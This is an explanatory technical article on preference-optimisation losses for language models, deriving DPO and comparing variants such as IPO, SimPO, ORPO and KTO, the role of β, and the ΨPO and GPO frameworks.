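# When a new alignment training objective differs meaningfully from existing ones

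## What is a preference objective, and why are there so many?

A preference objective is a formula for training a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training then moves the model towards the responses people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these formulas, DPO.

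Since then, researchers have published dozens of alternatives and presented most of them as improvements. Some change what a model learns, while others are DPO written in different symbols or with a setting rescaled. The two kinds are hard to tell apart by their formulas, so it helps to know where DPO comes from and which parts of it a researcher can change.

### From comparisons to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which appears in several of the papers below, contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two responses and a label showing which one a human preferred. According to Lambert's online textbook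 chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, an AI model judges the responses in most of the popular newer datasets.

Judgments of this kind are noisy, and a model of the noise is the usual way to get from comparisons to scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response a reward score r(x, y). The chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

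P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predictions, and DPO depends on this.

The model also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences do contain such cycles.

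### The RLHF objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the preference pairs, which makes the observed choices as likely as possible under Bradley–Terry. They then train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses, to maximise

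(average reward of responses sampled from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the SFT model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. Developers penalize this divergence because the reward model was trained on responses typical of the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable on responses unlike those. The penalty also keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one high-scoring answer. A larger β penalizes the same divergence more heavily.

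This problem has an exact solution. The KL term is itself an average over responses from π, so the two terms merge into one average, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns maximising into minimising, and leaves the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator is a positive number for each response, but these numbers do not add up to one. Call their sum over all responses Z(x). Dividing them by Z(x) turns them into a proper probability distribution, and the only side effect is an extra term, −log Z(x), that does not depend on π. What remains is the KL divergence between π and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

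π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β). Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives each 50%, and one has a reward higher by 1. The best policy gives the higher-reward response 73% when β = 1, 52.5% when β = 10, and 99.995% when β = 0.1.

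Nobody can apply this formula directly to a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach the solution by trial and error. The classic algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), samples responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model and raises the probability of choices that led to better scores than expected. It clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step.

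Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm related to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each response relative to the others. This comparison replaces the second network that PPO uses to predict the expected score. Both algorithms are online, meaning they train on responses the model produces as it learns, while offline methods train on a fixed dataset.

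### How DPO follows

Rafailov and colleagues inverted the solution. They asked which reward would make a given policy the best one, whereas the usual question is which policy is best for a given reward.

1. Take the logarithm of the solution and solve for the reward. This gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Write that expression for the chosen response and for the rejected one, and subtract, since Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so the term β log Z(x) is the same in both expressions and cancels. The sum that nobody could compute has gone.
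3. Put the difference into Bradley–Terry. The chance that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is now a formula in π_opt and π_ref alone.
4. Replace the unknown π_opt with the policy π under training, and choose π to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

Two abbreviations keep the result short. Let s(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the amount by which training has raised the log probability of a response. The margin is the difference between the two responses of a pair:

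ρ = s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)

It measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference policy does. The DPO loss for one pair is then

−log σ(βρ)

There is no separate reward model here and no sampling during training. Methods with these properties are called direct alignment methods. In a sense, β·s(y) is still a reward model because it scores each response, and Lambert remarks that people often miss this. Rafailov and colleagues proved that restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. Under mild assumptions, every reward function can be matched to one of the form β·s(y) that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the two predict the same preferences and have the same best policy.

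At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so ρ = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update pushes the log probability of the chosen response up and the log probability of the rejected response down, with a strength proportional to σ(−βρ). This weight starts at one half and falls to about 5% once βρ reaches 3, so the pairs the policy still ranks wrongly dominate the updates. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. Even with the weight, the chosen response can still become less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert describes both probabilities falling during training, with the rejected response's falling further.

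### What the variants change

Every step of this derivation contains a choice. The logistic curve −log σ comes from Bradley–Terry, which is an assumption about raters. The reference policy comes from the KL penalty, and the pairing comes from the form of the data. The procedure also assumes an earlier SFT stage. A researcher who doubts any of these can write a new loss. Trying it out takes little work, because in the code that Lambert reproduces, the DPO curve is a single line applied to log probabilities that the training program has already computed. This partly explains why there are so many preference objectives.

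The table gives the loss for one training example and omits the prompt x to save space. The symbols δ, γ and λ are fixed settings. The lengths of the two responses, n⁺ and n⁻, are counted in tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates. For ORPO, p(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)). For KTO, z₀ is the current KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy.

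| Method | Loss | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βρ) | None |
| IPO | (ρ − 1/(2β))² | Curve: a parabola with its lowest point at ρ = 1/(2β) |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − log π(y⁺) + log π(y⁻)) − λ log π(y_SFT) | Curve: a hinge, flat once the gap exceeds δ. No reference policy. Added SFT term on a target response y_SFT |
| SimPO | −log σ(β log π(y⁺)/n⁺ − β log π(y⁻)/n⁻ − γ) | No reference policy. Length normalisation. Curve shifted by γ |
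| ORPO | −log p(y⁺) − λ log σ(log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻)) | No reference policy. Length normalisation. Odds in place of probabilities. Added SFT term |
| KTO | Good response: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(s(y) − z₀))). Bad response: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − s(y)))) | No pairing: each response carries its own label. Curve: σ without the logarithm |

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the same margin as DPO but replaces DPO's loss curve with a parabola. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) derives IPO from a general family of objectives that also covers RLHF and DPO. The paper identifies a problem with DPO when a response wins every comparison in the data. In that case, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows towards infinity, whatever the value of β. IPO's loss is lowest at a finite margin, which is ρ = 5 when β = 0.1.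 At that margin, the policy favours the chosen response about 148 times more strongly than the reference policy did.

The same loss appears in several forms. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it as (βρ − 1/2)², which is the table's version multiplied by β². Raheja and Pochhi write (βρ − 1)², which has the same minimum as the table's version with β halved.

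Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) introduced SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback). Its hinge compares the raw log probabilities of the two responses, and the SFT term keeps the model near its starting point. Later papers often put βρ inside the hinge and add the reference policy, so the name can refer to two different formulas.

SimPO and ORPO both drop the reference policy, for different reasons. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) objected in *SimPO* that a positive DPO margin does not mean the model is more likely to write the chosen response. Suppose two responses of equal length have reference log probabilities of −120 for the chosen one and −100 for the rejected one. If training moves these to −115 and −105, the margin is 10, but the rejected response is still more likely. In their DPO runs, the chosen response had the higher average log probability in only about half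 of the training pairs. SimPO therefore scores a response by its average log probability per token, which also removes the disadvantage that long responses have when log probabilities are summed.

Meng and colleagues also count the saved memory as an advantage. This matters less than it seems, since Lambert notes that the reference policy's log probabilities can be computed once, before training, and stored. The drawback of dropping the reference policy is that β no longer means the same thing. In SimPO it only scales the score, and no term in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues report that the KL divergence stayed low anyway, which they attribute to small learning rates and varied data.

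ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) merges SFT and preference training into one stage. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on chosen responses only, and found that the log probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones. Imitation had taught the model the general style of the dialogues, which the rejected responses shared. Their loss keeps the imitation term and adds a penalty that separates the two responses.

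KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, makes the largest change to the data. DPO's loss is pairwise and depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, while KTO's is pointwise and scores each response separately. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In the loss, z₀ is the reference point, and the weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable responses count. An earlier experiment of theirs had suggested that pairs might be unnecessary. A simplified offline version of PPO, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B.

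### A short history

SLiC-HF and, slightly later, DPO appeared in May 2023. Both were attempts to avoid the computational demands and fragility of PPO. Human raters preferred summaries from SLiC-HF's 770-million-parameter model to those from a 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons. SLiC-HF never caught on, and Lambert finds it hard to reconstruct why. DPO took a few months to spread while users worked out that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. The chat model Zephyr-β made it popular in October 2023, the same month IPO appeared.

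The number of preference objectives surged in 2024, with KTO in February, ORPO in March and SimPO in May. That October, Zhao, Winata and colleagues analysed more than ten variants in *RainbowPO* (2024) and sorted their differences into seven components. They found that some authors had reused each other's ideas without noticing. For instance, ORPO already contained the length normalisation that became a selling point of SimPO. In January 2026, Raheja and Pochhi described "an embarrassment of riches" that left practitioners without guidance.

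New variants kept appearing through 2025 and 2026. *A-IPO* (2025) adds a term for how well a response fits the user's inferred intent. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) regulates the weight σ(−βρ) during training to keep it near a target level. *PORT* (November 2026) reweights individual tokens to cope with wrong preference labels, and *Proximal Preference Optimization* (November 2026) adds PPO's clipping to offline losses.

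### Why the original papers do not settle the matter

Nearly all of these papers report that the new method beats DPO. They rarely tested it under the same conditions as one another.

| Method | Paper | Models | Preference data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Zhao and colleagues | T5, 770 million and 11 billion parameters | Reddit summaries | An 11-billion-parameter ranking model; crowd workers |
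| DPO | Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2-large, GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B | Film reviews, Reddit summaries, Anthropic dialogues | A sentiment classifier; GPT-4; human raters |
| IPO | Azar and colleagues | No language model: toy problems with two to four actions | Invented preferences | None needed |
| KTO | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Mainly Pythia and Llama, 1.4 to 30 billion parameters | A mixture of three dialogue and forum datasets | Mainly GPT-4 |
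| ORPO | Hong and colleagues | OPT, Phi-2, Llama-2, Mistral | Anthropic dialogues, UltraFeedback | A reward model; GPT-4 |
| SimPO | Meng and colleagues | Mainly Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback prompts | GPT-4 Turbo |

Even the win rate, the headline number, has different baselines in different papers. Rafailov and colleagues counted wins against human-written summaries, and found 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues counted wins against the example responses used for SFT. The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, which Hong and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both used, counts wins against a version of GPT-4, so 15% can be a good result for a small model.

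The papers also contradict each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO at every scale from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Using Phi-2, Hong and colleagues measured win rates of 6.35% for ORPO and 0.78% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with all three losses and corrected the win rate for response length, DPO scored 15.1%, ORPO 14.7% and KTO 13.1%, while their own SimPO reached 21.5%. The papers differed in base model, data, tuning and judge as well as loss, so we cannot tell from their results which of these differences reversed the order.

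## In what senses can two objectives be the same?

Researchers call two preference objectives "equivalent" in at least five senses, which the table lists from strongest to weakest. The conclusions we can draw from a proof or an experiment depend on which sense it establishes.

| Sense | What has to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same formula | The loss for every policy, after renaming or rescaling a setting | Only the notation |
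| Same gradient | The direction of every update. Sizes may differ by one fixed positive factor | The speed of training |
| Same optimum | The population optimum: the policy that minimises the loss given unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution | The outcome with limited data, a limited model or a run that stops early |
| Same path | The sequence of models that a particular optimiser produces from the same start and data | The outcome under another optimiser or other settings |
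| Same results | Scores on a set of tests, after a separate search for each loss's best settings | The settings each loss needs, and anything the tests do not measure |

Two losses with the same formula have the same gradient. Two losses whose gradients are the same up to a positive constant factor have the same optimum, because multiplying a function by a positive constant does not move its lowest point. But losses with the same optimum can take a model along different paths, and real training runs usually end before they reach the optimum.

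### From the same formula to the same results

Azar and colleagues write IPO's target margin as 1/(2τ), while *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses β/2. Substituting β = 1/τ turns one formula into the other, so the choice of notation doesn't affect training. A reader can still mistake the effect of changing the parameter, because raising τ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, while raising this β lets it move further away.

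The hinge loss is a simple example of two losses whose gradients differ only by a constant factor. The loss max(0, 1 − βρ) equals β · max(0, 1/β − ρ). Dropping the β in front doesn't change the flat region or the update directions, but it makes the updates 1/β times as large. Accordingly, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open-source training library, describes β in the hinge loss as the reciprocal of the margin.

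The factor must be the same for every preference pair. On a single pair, the gradients of DPO and IPO lie along the same line, since both losses depend on the model only through ρ. But an update averages gradients over many pairs, and the two losses weight those pairs differently, so the averages generally point in different directions.

DPO's loss, −log σ(βρ), and the exponential loss, exp(−βρ/2), have the same optimum but different gradients. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists the exponential loss among several that researchers had long used for classification but had not yet applied to preference training. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, and let ρ be the policy's margin in favour of A. DPO's average loss on this pair is lowest when σ(βρ) = 0.8, which means βρ = log 4, about 1.39. The average exponential loss, 0.8 · exp(−βρ/2)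 + 0.2 · exp(βρ/2), is also lowest at βρ = log 4. For any other percentage, the same value of βρ still minimizes both losses, so they have the same population optimum whenever the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters.

The two losses take different paths because they weight badly ranked pairs differently. At βρ = 0, both give a pair a weight of 0.5. At βρ = −6, where the policy strongly favours the rejected response, DPO's weight is just under 1 and the exponential loss's is about 10. If that pair is mislabelled, the error has about ten times as much influence under the exponential loss. Changing the learning rate can't remove this difference, because it scales all pairs equally. Most proofs that a family of losses is equivalent concern the optimum, so they don't rule out differences of this kind.

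Smooth losses resemble each other early in training. Tang and colleagues write a general loss as f(βρ) and approximate it near ρ = 0 with a linear term and a quadratic term. The linear term favours a larger margin, and the quadratic term penalises distance from the reference policy. The result is IPO's loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. For DPO this ratio is one half, so DPO with β = 0.2 starts out much like IPO in the form (βρ − 1)² with β = 0.1. The approximation worsens as the policy moves away from the reference, and it does not cover the hinge loss, which has a corner.

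Tang and colleagues also provide evidence that different losses can produce similar results. They trained summarisation models with six loss functions and several values of β, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. All six losses reached similar peak performance at a similar KL divergence. The squared loss did best near β = 1, while most of the others did best near β = 10. Comparing them all at β = 1 would therefore have favoured the squared loss, and tuning β for each loss would have removed most of its lead. The finding covers only one task, and two models with equal win rates can still write different summaries.

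### Rescaling IPO

IPO shows how much a constant factor can matter in practice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives its loss as (ρ − 1/(2τ))², while Tang and colleagues give (βρ − 1)². The two have the same minimum when β = 2τ. Substituting this value gives

(2τρ − 1)² = 4τ² · (ρ − 1/(2τ))²

The second loss is 4τ² times the first, so its gradient is scaled by the same factor. At τ = 0.1 the factor is 0.04, so plain gradient descent on the second loss needs a learning rate 25 times higher to make the same updates.

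For example, if ρ is the only parameter, it might start at 0, with the minimum at ρ = 5 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step closes 20% of the remaining distance under the first loss but only 0.8% under the second, so after ten steps ρ reaches 4.46 in the first run and 0.39 in the second. Raising the second run's learning rate to 2.5 makes the two runs identical. Using 2.5 with the first loss makes training diverge, because each step overshoots the minimum and leaves ρ four times as far from it as before.

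At least two more scalings have been published. Azar and colleagues' final formula has an extra τ in front. The 2024 survey of preference tuning uses the form (τρ − 1/2)². *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also uses this form inside a proof, after dropping a constant factor, which is valid there because the proof concerns only the optimum. At τ = 0.1, the four versions compare as follows.

| Form of IPO | Lowest at | Loss at ρ = 0 | Gradient at ρ = 0 | Learning rate that matches the first form |
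|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ρ − 1/(2τ))² | ρ = 5 | 25 | −10 | 1× |
| τ(ρ − 1/(2τ))² | ρ = 5 | 2.5 | −1 | 10× |
| (2τρ − 1)² | ρ = 5 | 1 | −0.4 | 25× |
| (τρ − 1/2)² | ρ = 5 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 100× |

Retuning the learning rate fixes all of this only if the loss is the whole training objective. If a developer adds an SFT term with a fixed weight, that term has 100 times more weight relative to the last form of the loss than to the first, and the optimum changes.

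Code can add differences between objectives that rescaling can't explain. In an older edition of the TRL manual, Hugging Face notes that its IPO loss averages log probabilities over the tokens of a response, while its DPO loss sums them. If two responses have 200 tokens each, averaging only changes the scale, and a target of 5 per token equals a summed margin of 1,000. If their lengths differ, the code divides their log probabilities by different numbers and no single change of β can compensate, so the averaged IPO loss is a different objective from the summed one, even though both have the same name.

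### The two roles of β in DPO

Published descriptions of β contradict each other. In the RLHF objective, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses this reading and calls a higher β "more conservative". Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page also used this reading, suggesting values from 0.1 to 0.5 and adding, "We ignore the reference model as beta -> 0". *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the opposite, with larger values producing stronger updates and smaller ones tying the policy more tightly to the reference.

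*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) traces the confusion to β playing two roles at once. The first concerns noise in the preferences. Let λ be the weight of the KL penalty and s the amount of noise in raters' judgments, so that the chance of preferring one response over another is σ(reward difference / s). DPO's derivation replaces the reward difference with λρ, which gives σ(λρ/s). The β in the DPO loss is therefore λ/s, but this is hidden in the usual derivation because s is set to 1. Since only the ratio enters the loss, preference data alone cannot distinguish a strong KL penalty from low noise in raters' judgments.

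A small β thus corresponds to assuming that the raters are noisy, so the policy needs a larger margin to fit the same data. If 75% of raters prefer a response, the margin that fits this rate is about 11 at β = 0.1 and about 110 at β = 0.01. Under this interpretation, lowering β should move the policy further from the reference.

The second role is the size of each update. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

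−β · σ(−βρ)

The factor σ(−βρ) is DPO's usual weight on each pair, and the β in front scales every update. The derivative starts at −β/2, so halving β halves the first step. Kruzhilov checked this on the language model Qwen3-4B and found that the ratio of the initial gradient to β stayed constant to within about 2% while β varied by a factor of 20.

A smaller β puts the optimum further away but also makes the steps towards it shorter. Which effect is larger depends on the value of β and on when training stops.

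### What happened when β varied

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on about 36,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with values of β from 0.0005 to 0.3. Every run used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on small batches of data, with the same learning rate. Training used LoRA, a common method that updates only a small set of added weights. The table gives the per-token KL divergence from the reference policy and the mean margin on held-out pairs for some of these β values.

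| β | KL per token | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.833 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.994 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 0.842 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.290 | 45 |
| 0.075 | 0.066 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12 |

The values in the KL column rise to a peak near β = 0.0025 and then fall, whereas they would fall all the way down if β simply controlled the KL divergence. The runs at β = 0.002 and 0.005 ended almost equally far from the reference policy, although one β is two and a half times the other.

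A simple model accounts for the shape. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends once the gradient falls below some threshold t, which lumps together the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βρ) equal to t and solving for the margin gives

ρ_stop = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1), for β greater than 2t

When β is 2t or less, even the first gradient, β/2, does not exceed the threshold, and the model predicts no training. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the stopping margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6t and then shrinks roughly as log(β/t)/β. The measured peak lies between 0.0025 and 0.003, which puts t at about 0.0006 and the edge of the dead zone at about 0.0012.

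The model matches the shape of the curve but only roughly matches the details. At β = 0.001, inside the supposed dead zone, the policy still moved further than at β = 0.02. At the peak, the formula gives a margin of about 429, nearly three times the measured mean, though the formula gives an upper limit for one pair rather than an average over many. Kruzhilov also estimated t by fitting the whole curve and got 0.00064. Both estimates come from the same runs, so their agreement is a consistency check rather than an independent test.

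The usual reading of β still holds for the values most people use. Values from 0.1 to 0.5 are far above the peak in this experiment, and in that range a larger β kept the policy closer to its reference. The usual reading can fail when someone lowers β by a factor of 100 to free the policy from its reference. The threshold also depends on the training setup, so the peak may not be near 0.0025 for another model or learning rate.

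### A rewritten loss with the same optimum

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β and subtract a constant:

(1/β) · log((1 + exp(−βρ)) / 2)

For any β above zero, this loss has the same optimum as DPO. Its derivative is −σ(−βρ), without DPO's extra factor of β, so the first step is the same size for every β. The constant makes the loss start at zero for every β. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −ρ/2, a straight line that rewards a larger margin without limit. Training with β = 0 is possible, but it was the least stable setting in Kruzhilov's runs.

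The gradients of the original and rewritten losses differ only by the factor β. Multiplying the original's learning rate by β should therefore make their SGD runs match, and they did match closely. On HelpSteer3, with eight runs of each, the original won 54.7% of length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and the rewritten loss won 55.5%. The difference is well within the noise, and Kruzhilov claims no advantage over a properly tuned DPO.

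The rewriting matters when a researcher varies β without changing the learning rate. With the original loss, the stopping model predicts that the margin peaks as β varies. With the rewritten loss, it predicts a margin of (1/β) · log((1 − t)/t), which falls steadily as β grows. Two losses can therefore be interchangeable at every value of β and still differ in which β is best.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem, because β enters their gradients differently. The gradients of DPO, SimPO and KTO all carry a factor of β. In IPO, written as (ρ − 1/(2β))², the initial gradient is −1/β, so lowering β makes the updates larger. At β = 0.1, IPO's first gradient is 200 times DPO's, and at β = 0.01 it is 20,000 times. An SGD experiment that gave both methods the same β and learning rate would mostly compare step sizes.

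### How adaptive optimisers hide the effect

Developers rarely run into these extremes, because they usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Each update is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the sum of the square root of the second and a tiny constant ε, typically 0.00000001. Multiplying a loss by 0.04 multiplies both the first average and the square root of the second by 0.04, so the factor cancels except for the effect of ε. The four forms of IPO would therefore follow nearly the same path under Adam at a single learning rate, so whether two losses produce the same training path can depend on the optimiser.

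The cancellation fails when gradients are so small that ε dominates the denominator. Updates then shrink in proportion to β, as they do under SGD. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged responses, Kruzhilov estimated that the two terms in the denominator are equal at β ≈ 0.00000065 when training begins. This value of β falls as gradients grow. AdamW runs with β at or below 0.000001 barely moved the model from the reference policy, while a run at 0.001 learned normally. This contradicts the old advice that a vanishing β makes training ignore the reference model, although nobody would choose such values in practice. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, and a larger ε can both make updates shrink with β at less extreme values.

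Adam can remove only a factor common to all the gradients it averages. *SP^2DPO* gives each preference pair its own β, based on an analysis of what the pair is about. A pair with twice the β of another in its batch therefore starts with twice the weight, and no optimiser can cancel that difference. Because a larger β means a stronger update, at least at first, the paper's interpretation of β is more reasonable than the standard derivation suggests.

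### Why loss values do not compare across β

Even with Adam, the DPO loss can mislead people monitoring training, because it depends on β and the margin ρ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has shifted its preference twice as far from the reference.

Whole training runs can match in this way. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with two settings of β and learning rate that had the same product, and averaged four runs of each.

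| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| Final KL per token | 0.814 | 0.278 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |

Someone choosing between these runs by loss would see a tie or a slight advantage for the worse model. The pattern recurred on HelpSteer3, where the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 10. It was weaker on Anthropic's noisier dialogue data, where the validation losses differed by up to 0.03. Matching the product of β and learning rate therefore does not guarantee matching loss curves.

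Sometimes the DPO loss even ranks runs with different β backwards. As β shrinks, the loss approaches log 2, the value for a 50/50 guess, however well the policy separates the two responses. In an AdamW sweep with the rewritten loss, Kruzhilov computed the standard DPO loss on validation data. The run with β = 0.015 had the lowest loss, although it had learned the least. The run with β = 0 stayed at exactly log 2 throughout, although it was among those that had learned the most. Scoring every run with the same β avoids this problem. Kruzhilov used −log σ of the policy's raw log-probability gap, without β, and this ranked the runs correctly.

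All of these experiments trained models of 4 billion parameters or fewer with LoRA, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models or full fine-tuning. The algebra still holds for any loss that depends on β and the margin only through their product.

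## What do the general frameworks prove?

Several papers combine many preference objectives into one formula with a free part, and recover each known method through a particular choice of that part. A single theorem about the formula can then cover all of these methods. If the free part is too flexible, though, the formula fits any method, so showing that it fits another one proves nothing.

The two best-known frameworks, ΨPO and Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO), both include DPO and IPO, but ΨPO varies the goal of training, while GPO varies the shape of the loss function.

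### ΨPO varies the goal

Azar and colleagues designed ΨPO to avoid converting comparisons into reward scores, a step that RLHF and DPO both take through the Bradley–Terry model. ΨPO works directly with the share of raters who prefer one response to another. For each prompt, the policy π should maximise

(average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from π, and y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, such as the model that generated the dataset's responses. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, so a response never scores lower for being preferred more often.

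If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then the best policy under ΨPO is also the best policy under RLHF and DPO (Proposition 1 of the ΨPO paper).

1. Under Bradley–Terry, P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The log-odds function undoes σ, so Ψ returns r(y) − r(y′).
2. Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus the average reward of responses from μ. That average is the same for every y, so the objective equals RLHF's objective minus a constant and has the same best policy.
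3. Rafailov and colleagues had already shown that RLHF and DPO share their best policy.

The result applies only to the optimum, and it depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a prompt has three equally common responses, and that 90% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A leads B by 1.19 in average log-odds, but by only 0.83 in the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit the same data. RLHF and DPO would both use 0.83, because they have the same optimum even when Bradley–Terry fails.

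IPO uses the simplest choice, Ψ(q) = q, which makes the reward a response's average win rate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes IPO as the RLHF objective with a win rate as the reward. Unlike log-odds, a win rate stays finite when raters are unanimous.

Turning this goal into a trainable loss takes more work. The best policy has a margin of (win rate of y − win rate of y′) / β for every pair, so training could penalise squared deviations from that target. Nobody knows the win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that a single recorded choice can stand in for their difference. Using 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise changes the loss only by a constant. Counting each pair in both orders gives

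½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½ρ² = (ρ − 1/(2β))² + a constant

which is IPO's loss. They also prove that it has a single minimum if μ and the reference policy can produce the same set of responses.

The substitution works because Ψ is linear here. If Ψ were the log-odds function, a single recorded choice would give plus or minus infinity. ΨPO therefore defines a family of goals, and each new Ψ needs its own derivation before anyone can train with it.

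### GPO varies the loss curve

Tang and colleagues first treat reward learning as binary classification. The input is a pair of responses, the label is which one the rater preferred, and the prediction is the difference between the two responses' rewards. A prediction is correct if its sign matches the label. Counting errors gives a step-shaped loss with no useful slope, so classification methods usually replace the step with a curve f that slopes downwards at zero. Substituting βρ for the reward difference, as DPO does, turns any such curve into a preference loss, the average of f(βρ).

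The table lists six such curves, three of which had no counterpart in preference training in early 2024. Here z stands for βρ.

| Curve | f(z) | Preference method | Effect once the margin is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | Keeps raising the margin, ever more weakly |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | Pulls the margin back once z exceeds 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | Stops at z = 1 |
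| Exponential | e^(−z) | None | Keeps raising the margin, ever more weakly |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | None | Stops at z = 1 |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^z)² | None | Keeps raising the margin, ever more weakly |

"SLiC" here means the hinge applied to DPO's margin, without the SFT term of the original SLiC-HF.

According to Theorem 1, two ways of using the same curve f lead to the same policy. The first is to choose the policy that globally minimises the average of f(βρ). The second is to find a reward function that globally minimises the average of f(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), and then find the policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty. The proof reuses the substitution from DPO's derivation, which makes the two losses equal at matching rewards and policies, so a minimum of one is a minimum of the other.

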